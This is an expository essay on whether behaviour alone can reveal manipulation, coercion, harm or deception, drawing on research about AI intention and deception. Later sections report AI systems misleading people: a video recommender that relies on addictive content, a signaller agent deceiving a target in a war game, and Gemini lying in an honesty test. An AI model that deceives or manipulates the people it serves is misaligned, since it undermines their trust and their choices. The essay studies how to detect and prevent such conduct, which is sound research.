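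The proof by Richens and colleagues uses another matched pair, two worlds in which two actions have exactly the same outcome statistics. In one world, the first action harms more people than the second, and in the other it harms fewer. A factual objective gives each action the same score in both worlds, so in at least one of them the objective fails to rule out the more harmful action. The theorem shows that no factual objective is safe in all such conditions, but not how often they occur.

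### Disputes about harm

One could resist the example of the two drugs by denying that the risky drug is morally worse. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, favour an "interventionist" definition, on which a treatment is harmful if it lowers expected utility compared with the standard treatment. By this definition neither drug is harmful, since both raise the survival rate by 30 percentage points. Because the definition uses only average outcomes, a good trial is enough to apply it.

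Their main objection to counterfactual harm is that it can rank treatments in a circle. In their invented example, patients with latent tuberculosis can have strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics or no treatment. At least half do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A doctor who switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many people as it harmed would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, and leave most patients worse off than at the start.

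This is a good reason not to choose treatments by counting how many people do better on each, but a weaker objection to Richens and colleagues. Their measure takes account of how much each person loses, and it compares every treatment with the same default. Each treatment then gets a single score, so the ranking cannot be circular. Sawant and Stensrud also point out that the problem does not arise when there are only two possible outcomes, as with the two drugs.

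Other critics accept that the risky drug is worse but define harm differently. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) replace the default action with a default level of utility. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative would have led to a better one. Their follow-up, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), compares each drug with all the alternatives, including the other drug, and takes being cured as the default. The mild drug then harms the 16% of patients (0.2 × 0.8) who die after taking it but would have survived with the risky one. The risky drug harms all of the 20% of patients it kills, including those whom the disease would have killed anyway.

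*Quantifying Harm* also objects that if "no treatment" is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the default depends on the question. For a doctor who fails in a duty to give the mild drug, the right comparison is with giving it, so the expected harm of doing nothing is 0.3. For a passer-by with no such duty, the comparison is with doing nothing, so the harm is zero. They add that people usually describe a drug that works less well than its rival as less effective, not as harmful.

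Each side offers a case against the other's account of harm. Beckers and colleagues discuss a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. A simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays put and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had attempted a rescue. Richens and colleagues argue that their rivals' definition wrongly implies that the officer harmed the soldier, because it allows one to imagine a rescue while holding fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire.

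For measurement, the agreement between the two sides matters more than their dispute. Both consider the risky drug more harmful, and neither can calculate the harm from the 80% survival rate. Both also need a default that causal data cannot supply. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a matched pair. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, and on another occasion he considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The two stories can have the same causal structure and utilities. Yet many Americans would say that Batman harmed the waiter and merely failed to benefit Robin, because American waiters expect tips and depend on them. Someone who knew every cause and effect in both stories would still need to know what the waiter was entitled to expect.

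### One pattern of behaviour, many possible goals

These examples rest on the assumptions that patients want to live and that employees want lower fees. But in the app notification example, what the user wants is in doubt. One might hope to find out by watching the user for long enough.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that observing a person's behaviour is not enough to identify their goals. They assume that an observer knows the person's entire *policy*, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer tries to split this policy into a *reward function*, which represents the person's goals, and a *planner*, which represents how the person gets from goals to actions, including any mistakes and biases. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces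 that policy from that reward function.

The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces this policy whatever the goals are. Less trivial planners work too. Someone who drives to work every morning might want to get there and be good at it, or might want never to arrive and be so consistently wrong about how to avoid it that they turn up at nine every day. Both explanations fit every journey, although the second is absurd.

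Observing a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments would largely reveal its goals. An agent who always takes the shortest route to coffee, wherever the coffee is, presumably wants coffee. But if the observer does not know how rational the agent is, the backwards explanation fits the agent's behaviour in every environment as well as the sensible one does. More observation cannot help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows the agent's whole policy.

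Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner. The backwards explanation needs only one extra instruction to reverse both, so it is about as simple as the sensible one. Another very simple explanation is that people want to do exactly what they do and are perfectly rational about it. This takes little more than a description of the policy, and no explanation can be much shorter because every explanation has to generate the policy.

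Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of human goals and biases would be longer than these trivial explanations, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They present this as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments, such as how much detail it takes to describe a single bias. The argument about simplicity also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the realistic account is very short.

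The notification fits this framework neatly. Two explanations match the observed figures exactly:

| | Forgetful learner | Struggling quitter |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Open the app | Stay away |
| Achieves the goal without a notification | 60% of evenings | 40% of evenings |
| Achieves the goal with a notification | 90% of evenings | 10% of evenings |
| Opens the app without / with a notification | 60% / 90% | 60% / 90% |

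The notification corrects a lapse if the learner's explanation is right, and exploits a weakness if the quitter's is. The quitter's column is the learner's with both the goal and the planner reversed, so neither explanation fits the data better or is simpler.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a user's answer when asked what they want is also behaviour, and so is deleting the app or paying for a program that blocks it, as the quitter might. A sufficiently perverse planner could produce any of these. Taking the user's word for it requires assuming that people are usually sincere about what they want and usually know what it is. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this *normative assumptions*, and argue that people must share some of them, since they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

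The theorem is therefore less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds, because almost everybody accepts the assumption that people often mean what they say. But the theorem does show that a company cannot infer its users' wishes from its usage logs without assuming something about how well users pursue those wishes. If the company made the common assumption that people choose what they want, it would count every opened notification as a service to the user, including those the quitter opened.

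Some researchers have tried weaker assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one such paper, then under review, as promising. In it, a program starts with a model of a person's reasoning as roughly rational, then adjusts the model to fit the person's systematic errors. This avoids treating every lapse as a preference, but it still requires an assumption about rationality in addition to the observed behaviour.

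With software, it may also be possible to inspect the program. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his confidence that his cards are better. Either motive would lead her to call, but the two correspond to different programs, one estimating her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. Someone who could read the program could tell which motive she had, provided that the variables in it meant what their names suggested.

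Armstrong and Mindermann use the same framework to distinguish informative advertisements from manipulative ones. They say an agent *overrides* a person's goals if it puts the person in a situation where their usual way of acting serves those goals badly. This definition would classify the two notifications correctly, but only after someone had determined what each user wanted. It also has no natural zero point. Failing to make a person perfectly rational counts as overriding their goals, so an app could override the forgetful learner's goals by not sending a reminder.

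### Definitions and proxies

The equal-inputs argument shows that a behaviour-only measure cannot be right in every case, as a definition of manipulation must be. The measure might still be a useful *proxy* for manipulation, meaning something that tends to go with it and is easier to observe. Doctors find thermometers useful as a guide to infection, even though fever and infection can each occur without the other.

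Suppose that a platform carries 1,000 persuasive messages, of which 100 are manipulative, and that a large shift in behaviour follows 40% of the manipulative messages but only 10% of the honest ones. If the platform flags every message that produced a large shift, it will flag 40 manipulative messages and 90 honest ones. Manipulative messages would make up 31% of the flagged group, compared with 10% of all messages, which would help a team decide what to investigate. It would be a poor basis for punishing the senders, since more than two thirds of the flagged messages would be honest. Experiments with artificial agents provide some evidence on whether large shifts actually go with manipulation.

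Even a good behavioural proxy depends on a definition of manipulation that doesn't come from behaviour. To learn that large shifts follow 40% of manipulative messages and 10% of honest ones, someone first has to sort a sample of messages by other means, such as checking whether they were true and what the senders knew. The behavioural measure can then extend those judgements to messages that nobody has examined.

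A proxy can also stop working when conditions change. Richens and colleagues give an example using a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole based on clinical trial data. The dose with the greatest average effect on symptoms was 19.3 mg a day, but a somewhat lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the effect by only 2%. Finding such a dose properly requires estimating what would have happened to each patient without the drug. A simpler method penalises doses whose results vary a lot between patients. In the original model, results varied more at higher doses, so this penalty also led to lower, less harmful doses.

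Richens and colleagues then altered the model so that untreated patients varied widely and higher doses reduced this variation. The same penalty now selected a dose that did both less good and more harm than the dose with the greatest average effect. Variability had been a proxy for harm only because both happened to rise with the dose.

A measure of influence could fail in a similar way, particularly if influencers know about it. If a platform investigated only large shifts in behaviour, a manipulative sender could split one large shift into many small ones. The correlation between large shifts and manipulation, which justified the measure, would then weaken because the platform was using the measure.

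Where a proxy is too unreliable, a worst-case limit may be safer. Richens and colleagues suggest replacing the unknown true rate of harm with the highest rate consistent with the outcome data. A decision-maker who requires a certain ratio of benefit to harm can then be sure of meeting it. But the limit is 20% for both the mild drug and the risky one, so a doctor who relied on it would have no reason to prefer the mild drug, which never kills anyone.

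## What more detailed behavioural data can separate

A defender of behavioural measures can reply that two action distributions capture very little of what happened. An observer at the fork could also check whether the bridge was standing, watch what happens when the farmer is away, tell travellers afterwards how the farmer influenced them, and see how the farmer reacts when circumstances change. All of this is behaviour in a broad sense, or at least observable. Each addition distinguishes the two cases in some of the matched pairs.

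### Whether the statement was true

The easiest data to add is the state of the world, in this case a daily record of whether the bridge is standing. When the honest farmer gives a warning, the bridge is out with probability 1. When the fabricator gives one, it is out with probability 0.1, the same as on any other day. The honest farmer's messages therefore remove all 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the bridge, while the fabricator's remove none. A few inspections are enough to reveal the difference, because the chance that two of the fabricator's warnings are both true is only 1%.

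The same check separates the real threat from the bluff, but more slowly. Anyone can go and look at a bridge, but the farmer would set the dogs only on travellers who ignore the threat, and only about ten in 100 do. If the threat deterred everyone, nobody would find out whether the farmer meant it.

A true threat passes the check as easily as a true warning. "Anyone who crosses that bridge will get hurt" is at least as reliable when it comes from the man who would hurt them as when it comes from a neighbour who has heard about him.

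Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a lie from a mistake. Suppose one farmer relies on an imperfect river gauge, so that one warning in twenty is false, and another always knows the state of the river but lies in one warning out of twenty. Only the second farmer deceives anyone, but both are right 95% of the time, and a record of their warnings and the condition of the bridges looks the same for both.

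### Whether the speaker controls the harm

To distinguish the man who threatens a beating from the neighbour who reports his plan, the observer needs to know how the beating depends on the speaker. Measures of influence usually compare speech with silence, but that comparison can't separate these cases, because the man beats anyone who crosses the bridge even if the speaker says nothing. The cases differ only when the speaker is absent. Crossing is just as dangerous when the neighbour is away, but it is safe when the man is away.

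Even observing what happens when the speaker is absent can mislead. A woman with flu calls through her door that visitors will catch it if they come in. She is warning them, not threatening them, yet the danger would disappear if she were somewhere else. The man at the bridge is making a threat, but he might have cousins who would do the beating while he was away. A better comparison is with a case in which the speaker decides not to harm anyone. That decision would make the bridge safe if the man made it, whether or not he had cousins, but the danger would remain if the neighbour or the sick woman made it. An observer may have to wait a long time for the speaker to make that decision, or pay the speaker to make it.

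None of this applies to two of the earlier pairs, because neither involves an announced harm. In one, the farmer recommends the inn for a commission. In the other, the language app sends notifications to both a forgetful learner and someone trying to quit.

### What the target does after learning how it works

A popular rule of thumb is that influence is manipulative if it would stop working once the target knew about it. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, use their own version of this rule, the hypothetical disclosure test, to measure the *degree* of manipulation. They use two other conditions, Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty, to decide whether an act is manipulative at all.

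At the fork, the observer would tell each traveller everything about the message, including whether it was true and why the farmer gave it. If the traveller then acts on the facts, the three kinds of extra data give these results:

| Message | Chance of the announced harm on crossing | Same chance if the speaker decided to harm nobody | Probability of turning back after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
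| Honest warning | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Fabricator's warning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Real threat | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Bluff | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Disclosure removes the effect of both messages that depended on a false belief, but not the effect of the real threat, because a traveller who knows all about the dogs still has good reason to avoid them.

Several open forms of pressure pass the test for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that Irving might use to get his friend Tonya to do something. Some work only if she doesn't notice them, but he could also nag her, or make it clear that he will sulk or end the friendship if she refuses. He conceals nothing in these last cases, and explaining the tactic to Tonya would not make it less unpleasant.

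The test fits best with the idea that manipulation is *hidden influence*, meaning influence that the victim is unaware of or could not easily become aware of. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) calls this perhaps the most influential idea about manipulation. The idea neatly distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are open, but the paper argues that hiddenness is unlikely to be a reliable criterion. On one reading, any influence from AI-generated content would be manipulative if nobody had declared the content's source. The definition also implies that a manipulator who admits what they are doing is no longer manipulating anybody, even if the target still gives in.

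A fair number of experiments have tested how people respond to disclosure, mostly with nudges. A *nudge* is a change in how someone presents a choice that steers people without restricting their options or paying them, such as a *default* (for example, a box ticked in advance). Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 comparisons from 23 publications and found that people who received an explanation of the nudge followed it somewhat more often than people who did not. The philosopher Luc Bovens had conjectured the opposite in 2009, writing that nudges "work best in the dark".

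The evidence is narrow, since 88% of the comparisons concerned defaults and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. The effect also disappeared when Bruns and colleagues looked only at the few studies that included a group with no nudge. Still, the evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that defaults depend on secrecy.

The implication for the test depends on why defaults work. If people keep the ticked box because they take it as a recommendation, the default gives them a reason and should pass. If they keep it out of inertia, the default exploits a weakness that an explanation does not remove, but it still passes. Similarly, the person trying to quit the language app probably already knows what the notifications are for. The commission at the inn might also keep its effect after disclosure, since Salvi and colleagues' participants went on choosing sponsored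 books after a warning.

Disclosure can also undo harmless influence. If you suggested dinner at eight to get someone to their surprise party, telling them why would ruin the surprise. People may also resist a good suggestion because they dislike being steered. Bruns and colleagues mention this reaction as one reason to expect disclosure to weaken nudges. So a drop in influence after disclosure is evidence that something was hidden, but the observer still has to ask what it was.

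### How the influencer adapts

An observer can tell the paid farmer from the kind one by stopping the innkeeper's payments and seeing who still recommends the inn. The same method separates the mistaken farmer from the liar, since a new river gauge would end the mistakes but not the lies.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) turns this idea into a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for it if that action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy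 the car, even though he knew that he would.

The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂. It requires that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\big]$$

The left side is the agent's expected utility from the policy it follows. The right side is what it would get from the alternative if the outcomes Y, in the circumstances W, took the values they have under π. The agent intends those outcomes only if Y and W are as small as possible, meaning that removing anything from them makes the inequality fail. This condition excludes side effects such as Alice's car. The definition also covers means to an end, so a robot that has to get coffee beans to make coffee intends to get the beans.

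Applying this definition requires knowing the agent's utility and beliefs. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, which requires knowing only what policy the agent would adopt after each possible change to its environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is certain. As before, the set of outcomes and circumstances must be the smallest possible.

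They prove that the two versions agree under two assumptions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, which means that after any change to its environment it adopts a policy with the highest possible expected utility. It must also choose a policy over the alternative only if that policy gives it strictly more utility.

To prove this, suppose the agent switches from π to π̂ once the outcome is certain. Because the agent is optimal, π̂ must now be at least as good as π. But fixing the outcome at the value it already had under π doesn't change how good π is, so π̂ is now at least as good as π was originally, which is the inequality above. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds. If π̂ is strictly better once the outcome is certain, an optimal agent switches to it. If the two are equally good, the agent switches by the second assumption.

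Few real systems are robustly optimal, and the behavioural version on its own is very permissive. It counts a thermostat as intending to keep the room warm, because the thermostat turns off the boiler when the sun warms the room enough. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the better a system can be described as rational.

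### A recommender that can please or addict its users

Ward and colleagues illustrate their definition with a program that recommends videos. Half of the users like comedy and half like drama, and the program can infer each user's taste from their past choices. It can show a comedy, a drama or an addictive video. Users watch if the video matches their taste or is addictive, and the program gets a utility of 1 if they watch and 0 if they don't. It therefore has two optimal policies, a helpful one that always matches the user's taste and an addictive one that always shows addictive videos. Every user watches with probability 1 under both policies, so the two are another matched pair.

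By the definition, the program with the addictive policy intends all its users to watch, which agrees with Ward and colleagues' conclusion. The test compares this policy with the alternative of always showing the wrong genre, which nobody watches. With nothing fixed, the inequality is 1 ≤ 0, which is false. If watching were certain for everyone, it would be 1 ≤ 1, which is true. If watching were certain only for comedy fans, it would be 1 ≤ 0.5, which is false, so both groups have to be included. Every number in this calculation is the same for the helpful policy, so both recommenders intend the user to watch, and this intention does not separate them.

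Comparing the two policies directly with each other doesn't separate the recommenders either. Both policies give a utility of 1, so the inequality holds with nothing fixed, and neither recommender intends anything relative to the other. Because neither policy is strictly better, a recommender that follows either one also breaks the theorem's second assumption when the other is the alternative. The theorem does apply with a worse alternative, such as the wrong genre, but then both recommenders switch to that alternative as soon as watching is certain, so they again look the same.

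A different change to the user does separate them. Ward and colleagues describe a hypothetical user who is immune to addictive content and watches only videos that match their taste:

| Change to the user | Watching under the helpful policy | Watching under the addictive policy | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | Either policy |
| Watches whatever is on | 1 | 1 | Anything |
| Immune to addictive videos | 1 | 0 | Helpful policy |
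| Watches only addictive videos | 0 | 1 | Addictive policy |

The addictive recommender has to change its policy for a user who is immune to addiction, but the helpful one does not. An observer who could test both on such a user would know which had been relying on addiction.

The last row, which is not in Ward and colleagues' example, shows the reverse case. If users responded only to addictive videos, the *helpful* recommender would have to change. So the test checks which susceptibility each policy relies on. Someone first has to decide that responding to one's own taste is healthy and that responding to addictive videos is a weakness, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no one can decide this from the user's choices alone.

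The last row also shows that the helpful recommender helps its users only while doing so serves its goal. It has the same goal as the addictive one and would become addictive as soon as that served the goal better. A recommender whose utility came from matching users' tastes would keep showing comedies to comedy fans even if they stopped watching. All three recommenders keep an ordinary user watching, but they react differently when the user changes. The paid farmer and the kind one can be told apart in the same way.

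Intention can separate the two original recommenders if the model includes why people watch. Suppose it has one variable for whether the video suits the user's taste and another for whether it creates a craving, and either is enough to make the user watch. If the craving were certain whatever video was shown, the addictive recommender could show anything, so it intends the craving as a means to getting the user to watch. By the same reasoning, the helpful one intends to suit the user's taste. This distinction is natural, but it again requires someone to have labelled the craving.

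None of this helps with the two users of the language app, because the same program sends both notifications and would adapt in the same way to any change.

### Trying the definition on real systems

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin in front of it, the program ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. A program trained with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was.

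One test of the language model GPT-4 involved adding a sentence to a request. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

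In another test that went wrong, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the extra sentence shifted its balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than make one outcome certain, and it is hard to change only one fact when testing a language model.

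### Deception defined by behaviour

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a related definition of deception. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the statement, and S does not believe it. Belief is also defined by behaviour here, so an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false.

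Their example is a small war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice and then decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller.

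In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller that defends gets 2 points, whereas an honest retreat would bring on an attack and earn only 1. All three conditions for deception hold when the signaller is weak:

- If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack.
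- The target acts as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and would attack if it had seen weakness. It therefore has a false belief.
- The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak. It therefore does not count as believing that it is strong.

By the same reasoning, the signaller does not count as believing that it is *weak*, since its behaviour doesn't depend on its type. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), which adopts the same definition, notes that behaviour cannot reveal an agent's belief about something the agent does not respond to. The definition still works here because it requires only the absence of a belief.

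It also works at the fork. The fabricator gives warnings whatever the state of the river, so does not believe them, and would keep quiet if travellers were certain to stay away from the orchard. The farmer with the faulty gauge believes the warnings, and if this farmer also avoids the bridge, the mistake is visible in behaviour. A real threat involves no false belief, so it is not deception, however objectionable it may be.

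Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents that do not deceive. One method removes the signaller's ability to influence the target during training. Another, called shielding, checks each new policy and rejects it if it is deceptive. Both produced honest signallers in the war game. In a second game, the target bet on a number that only the signaller could see, and the signaller could score only by influencing the bet. The signaller usually scored most when the bet was correct, but one time in ten it could score more by misleading the target. The agent without influence learned nothing, while the shielded agent learned the best honest policy. Suppressing all influence therefore prevented helpful signals as well as deceptive ones. Shielding avoided this problem, but it had to check every possible situation, which is feasible only in a very small game.

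### Whether language models have beliefs to detect

The war game's programmer knows each agent's observations and goals, but researchers studying language models can't be sure of either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples of language models that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

A strategy can be hard to tell from a learned habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be misleading its owner about needing the toilet, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. One could find out by watching how the dog responds to a sceptical owner, which again tests how the influencer adapts. Smith and colleagues recommend similar experiments with language models, but these require knowing what the model believes in each variation of the experiment.

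It is hard to establish that a model is lying, because a prompt can change its beliefs or simply invite it to play a part. One honesty test casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as expected, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. Smith and colleagues also told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, and had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false answers were sincere.

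They add that an observer who knows what an agent wants can usually infer its beliefs from its actions. An animal's wants are fairly predictable, but it is unclear what a language model wants, if anything. People also reveal their beliefs when their actions contradict their words. A chatbot that only talks provides no such evidence, and when it contradicts itself, it is not obvious which statement reflects its belief.

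Later experiments give some grounds for optimism. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to different questions about the same case. The cases involved kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 prompts asking for probabilities, decisions and bets. They inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

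For the best models, asking for a probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. But none of these models had a reason to hide its opinion, and Smith and colleagues argue that questioning becomes unreliable exactly when a model is maintaining a lie. The beliefs were also not very stable. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their probabilities came from which line of reasoning they happened to follow. It may make more sense to ask what a model believes in a particular conversation than what it believes in general.

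Actions can be misleading too. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had a fairly small language model find its way through a maze. In three cases that they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it regardless. An observer who judged it by its moves would have concluded that it hadn't noticed the wall. (The reports came from separate queries, so one could also doubt, as Smith and colleagues might, that the model had the same belief when it moved.)

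Okcu and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices. By their measure, the gap between the model's actions and the best actions given its beliefs shrank by about 43% when it reasoned before moving. Inferring belief from behaviour may therefore be safer with models that reason first, though a gap remained in this experiment.

### Two threats that differ only in who has the right

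Even if all these practical problems were solved, and the observer knew what the influencer and the target would do in every possible situation, one could still construct a matched pair.

Two women each guard a bridge and tell approaching riders, "If you cross, I'll take your horse until you pay a fine." Both mean it, both could change their minds, and both want a quiet bridge. A rider who hears either woman turns back with probability 0.9, and that probability stays the same if the rider learns everything about her plans and motives. The women would also react identically to any change in circumstances, including the discovery of a deed to the bridge, because neither cares who owns it. Only one of them owns her bridge, and local custom lets an owner hold a trespasser's horse until the rider pays. The other woman has no more right to the bridge she guards than the riders do.

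The two cases match on truth, control, disclosure and adaptation, yet most people would say that the owner is enforcing a rule, perhaps a harsh one, and that the other woman is extorting money. The observer could add data on how the local court behaves. The court would presumably side with the owner, but a corrupt one might support both women or neither. The observer could also find out that one woman bought her bridge while the other just moved in. That would separate the cases only for someone who already accepted that buying a bridge gives a person rights over it and that moving in does not.

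Formal definitions of coercion raise the same question. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes coercion as often involving a threat to make someone worse off than a reference level. Whether either woman's threat does this depends on whether that level already includes the freedom to cross her bridge.

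## What philosophers say makes influence coercive or manipulative

The two women guarding their bridges differ only in what they have a right to do. Depending on what coercion is, either both women coerce the riders or only the one with no claim to her bridge does. Philosophers have argued about how to define coercion since 1969, and about manipulation for nearly as long. They disagree about which facts matter, but few of the facts they propose could appear in a list of the target's probabilities.

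### Nozick's conditions

Most recent work on coercion starts from Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion gives a simplified version of his analysis, with six conditions. For the farmer who threatens to set the dogs on anyone who crosses, they are:

1. The farmer aims to keep the traveller from crossing.
2. The farmer tells the traveller something.
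3. According to what the farmer says, if the traveller crosses, the farmer will do something that makes crossing less attractive than staying away.
4. The traveller finds this credible.
5. The traveller does not cross.
6. Part of the traveller's reason for not crossing is to make the farmer less likely to do it.

The farmer coerces the traveller if and only if all six conditions hold. The real threat and the bluff can both meet them, because the third condition depends on what the farmer says, not on whether there are any dogs. The honest warning and the invented flood both fail that condition, because the harm would come from the river. A farmer who invents a flood deceives the traveller but does not coerce them.

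Only one condition, that the traveller does not cross, is about behaviour, and travellers meet it equally often after all four messages. The last condition is about the traveller's reasons, which can differ even when the behaviour is the same. Kiener describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity. This is not coercion by Nozick's conditions, though it would look like any other robbery to a bystander.

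Suppose 100 travellers hear the threat about the dogs. On Nozick's view, the farmer has not coerced the ten who cross anyway. Of the 90 who turn back, up to 20 would have done so without the threat, and whether the farmer coerced them depends on whether the dogs became part of their reason for turning back. He could therefore have coerced anywhere from 70 to 90 travellers. Dahl's subtraction gives only the net change, which is 70.

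### Better or worse off than what?

In both threats and offers, the speaker will do one thing if and only if the target does another. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but it could be an offer from a company that sells a life-saving drug.

One can tell a threat from an offer by comparing the half of the proposal that the target likes less with a *baseline*, the course of events used to judge whether the proposal makes the target better or worse off. For the robber's victim, that half is keeping the money and being shot. People normally keep their money without being shot, so the proposal is a threat. For a travel agent's customer, it is keeping the money and getting no holiday. That is what normally happens to people who don't pay for one, so the proposal is an offer.

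Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean either likely or morally required. Kiener calls the first the statistical baseline and the second the moral baseline. The two are usually the same, but Nozick devised a case in which they differ.

A slave owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave can now avoid a beating, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick resolves the conflict by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

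This case is a single event, unlike the matched pairs at the fork, which each consist of two events with the same score. Its probabilities and motives are fixed, but whether it is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline. More observation would not settle which it is, because even with a complete record of the plantation, we would only learn that beatings are normal there. The reference distributions in measures of influence have the same limitation, because none of them describes what the target ought to be free to do.

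Michael Gorr and Alan Wertheimer both criticized Nozick's use of preferences. Gorr argued that if preferences matter when the baselines diverge, they should also matter when the baselines agree. But most people would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a company that threatens to cut off customers who don't pay appears to coerce them. Wertheimer relied on morality instead. On his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights, and a threat is coercive only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. By this test, the woman who owns her bridge does not coerce the riders as long as the local custom is just, but the other woman does if a rider cannot reasonably risk losing a horse.

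David Zimmerman proposed judging an offer against a baseline that depends on what the person making it has already done. Suppose an employer on an island offers a destitute person a job at a pittance, and also stops anyone on the island from building a boat. The job is better than no job but worse than the life the person could have had on the mainland, so Zimmerman considers the offer coercive. The encyclopedia entry objects that the employer coerces people by preventing them from leaving, not by offering the job. On either view, identifying the coercion requires knowing who stopped people from building boats, which the person's acceptance of the job does not reveal.

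### A desire too strong to resist

In *Coercion and Moral Responsibility* (1973), Harry Frankfurt set a stricter condition: a threat coerces only if it arouses in the victim a desire to avoid the penalty that is "so powerful that it will move him to perform the required action", whether or not he wants to perform it or thinks it reasonable. He thought that coercion relieves its victims of moral responsibility for what they do, and that merely having a good reason to comply does not.

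Few philosophers have followed Frankfurt in requiring an overpowering desire for coercion. Many people respond to threats rationally, and it would be odd to say that a robber had not coerced someone who calmly decided that a wallet was worth less than a life. If an overpowering desire were enough for coercion, an irresistible offer would also be coercive. Joel Feinberg's milder view, which requires only enough pressure to make the choice unfree, has similar problems. It implies that someone with a terrible fear of pats on the back could be coerced by the threat of one.

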